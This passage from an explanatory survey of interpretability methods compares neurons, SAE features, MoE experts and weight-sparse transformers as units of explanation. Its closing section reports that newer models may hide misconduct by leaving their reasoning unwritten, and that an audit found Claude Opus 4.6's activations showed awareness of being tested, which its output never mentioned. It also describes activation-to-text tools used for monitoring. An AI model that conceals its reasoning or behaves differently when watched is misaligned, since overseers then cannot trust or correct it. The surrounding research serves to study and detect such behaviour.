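That result seems to conflict with Arora and colleagues' finding that neuron circuits can be about as small as SAE circuits, but the two studies chose their neurons differently. Ameisen and colleagues kept neurons with high activations, whereas Arora and colleagues kept those with large effects on the answer. A strongly active neuron can have little effect on the answer, and a positive threshold also discards the large negative activations of gated neurons.

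The baseline therefore shows that neurons are a poor choice when a researcher selects them by activation alone. It doesn't compare CLTs with the best available neuron circuits. Ameisen and colleagues expected graphs of raw neurons to still produce interesting findings.

### A shared benchmark

Comparisons like these are hard to interpret when each study uses its own tasks and scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to give researchers a common test. One part scores circuit-finding methods by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes. Edge attribution with integrated gradients did best on average. Exact patching of every edge did not always score highest, perhaps because edges interact.

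The other part asks which units best locate a "causal variable", meaning an intermediate result that the model is supposed to compute. In 17 + 25, for example, the variable could be the carried 1. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on 17 + 25 and on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried.
2. Copy the units that supposedly represent the carried digit from the second run into the first.
3. Check whether the answer changes from 42 to 32.

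The score is the percentage of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores across layers include:

| Units copied | Position of the correct option | Carried digit | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 74 | 54 | 58 |
| Plain entries of the vector | 69 | 47 | 53 |
| Principal components | 72 | 37 | 48 |
| SAE features | 55 | 38 | 50 |
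| The whole vector | 47 | 35 | 47 |

SAE features scored lower than plain entries in all 16 comparisons across models and variables, although sometimes by only one or two points. Distributed alignment search did best overall. It has an advantage because it uses examples of the variable to learn directions that make the swap work, whereas the other methods, except copying the whole vector, use training only to select which existing units to copy. A researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for can't use such directions.

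Most of the plain entries labeled "neurons" in the benchmark are entries of the residual stream, not activations inside an MLP block. The result is therefore evidence against these SAEs, but it doesn't support neurons in the sense used here. It also doesn't show that single entries are meaningful, because the method selects a set of entries, and a large set can contain the information about a variable even if no entry in it has a clear meaning.

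*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) has since reported substantial gains in scores from methods that transform the vector nonlinearly, which suggests that some variables don't correspond to fixed directions.

### Experts as units

In mixture-of-experts models, each expert is a ready-made unit between the neuron and the block, so researchers don't have to train a second network.

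*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) first tested whether neurons inside experts are easier to read than those in dense models. It used the same kind of probe as Gurnee and colleagues on 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and LaTeX elements. Each probe could use 1 to 64 neurons. In experts, probes with one neuron often did nearly as well as those with 64, but in dense models they did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many.

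Models that use a smaller share of their experts per token also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

The comparison may favor the experts, though. For each concept, the researchers kept the best result from any layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, from any expert. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, so it had many more chances to score high. The researchers also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, and inneratom-ai found that this kind of sorting can make neurons look selective.

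This filtering can distort the probes' F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive labels that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A probe that labels every token positive scores 0.67 when half the tokens fit the concept, but 0.95 when the router sends an expert a set of tokens of which 90% fit. Unless the classes are rebalanced after filtering, some of the advantage could come from the router.

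Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. For each expert, they collected the 20 texts on which it added the largest vector to the residual stream, along with the tokens it promoted there, and had a language model write a one-sentence description. Another model used the description to distinguish 10 texts that activated the expert from 10 that activated other experts. Descriptions of most experts in the layers they examined had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

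To test whether the descriptions predict what experts do, the researchers wrote new prompts for 30 experts in OLMoE. For example, on "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert that completes idioms should be active on the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert a prompt was written for was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. On prompts written for other experts, the router skipped it 80% of the time.

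OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so being among the top eight may mean only that the router selected the expert. A random expert would go unselected 87.5% of the time, so the 80% is no better than chance. The results on the matching prompts are far above chance, but they mainly show that the descriptions predict when an expert is used. The researchers did not ablate the experts to see whether the model needed them.

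As a unit, an expert also has the same weaknesses as a whole MLP block.

### Models with most of their weights set to zero

All these methods analyze the model as it is. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) instead trains small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

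Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream. This gives the entries a meaning they lack in an ordinary model, because rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero.

The researchers tested models on 20 simple tasks, each requiring a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced every node outside it with that node's average activation. The nodes were single neurons, single entries in attention heads, and connections to single entries of the residual stream. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance, so the models needed them.

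One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the second neuron, whose sign determines which mark the model produces.

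Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a high average means the list is nested. The researchers predicted that this would fail on long lists, because two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, the same as one among 10. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an error is much stronger evidence for an explanation than describing the behavior the explanation was built from.

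Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights have smaller circuits but predict text less well. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. They also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

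Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match leading models, so they also tried using sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test.

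*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses single weights as the unit of explanation. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models.

Parameter decomposition has a similar goal but does not require retraining the model. It splits the existing weights into a sum of simple parts, chosen so that only a few matter for each input. The parts would describe the computation directly, rather than the activations it produces. Ameisen and colleagues noted in 2025 that such methods had shown initial success only in small-scale settings.

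### A change of priorities

Two of the groups that did most to develop these units have since moved away from explaining whole networks. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with more direct uses in safety. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on December 3 that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

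Part of the reason is urgency. Lindsey writes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misconduct. Investigators also need to find out why models misbehaved in real incidents. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text have progressed faster.

One such tool uses no small units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a residual stream vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. A better reconstruction implies that the description contains more of the vector's information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations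 indicated that it was being tested, although its output never mentioned this.

An auditor can use such a description to learn what information is present at one point in the model. It doesn't identify the heads or neurons that produced that information, so someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer still needs a circuit. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind for monitoring, but its team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
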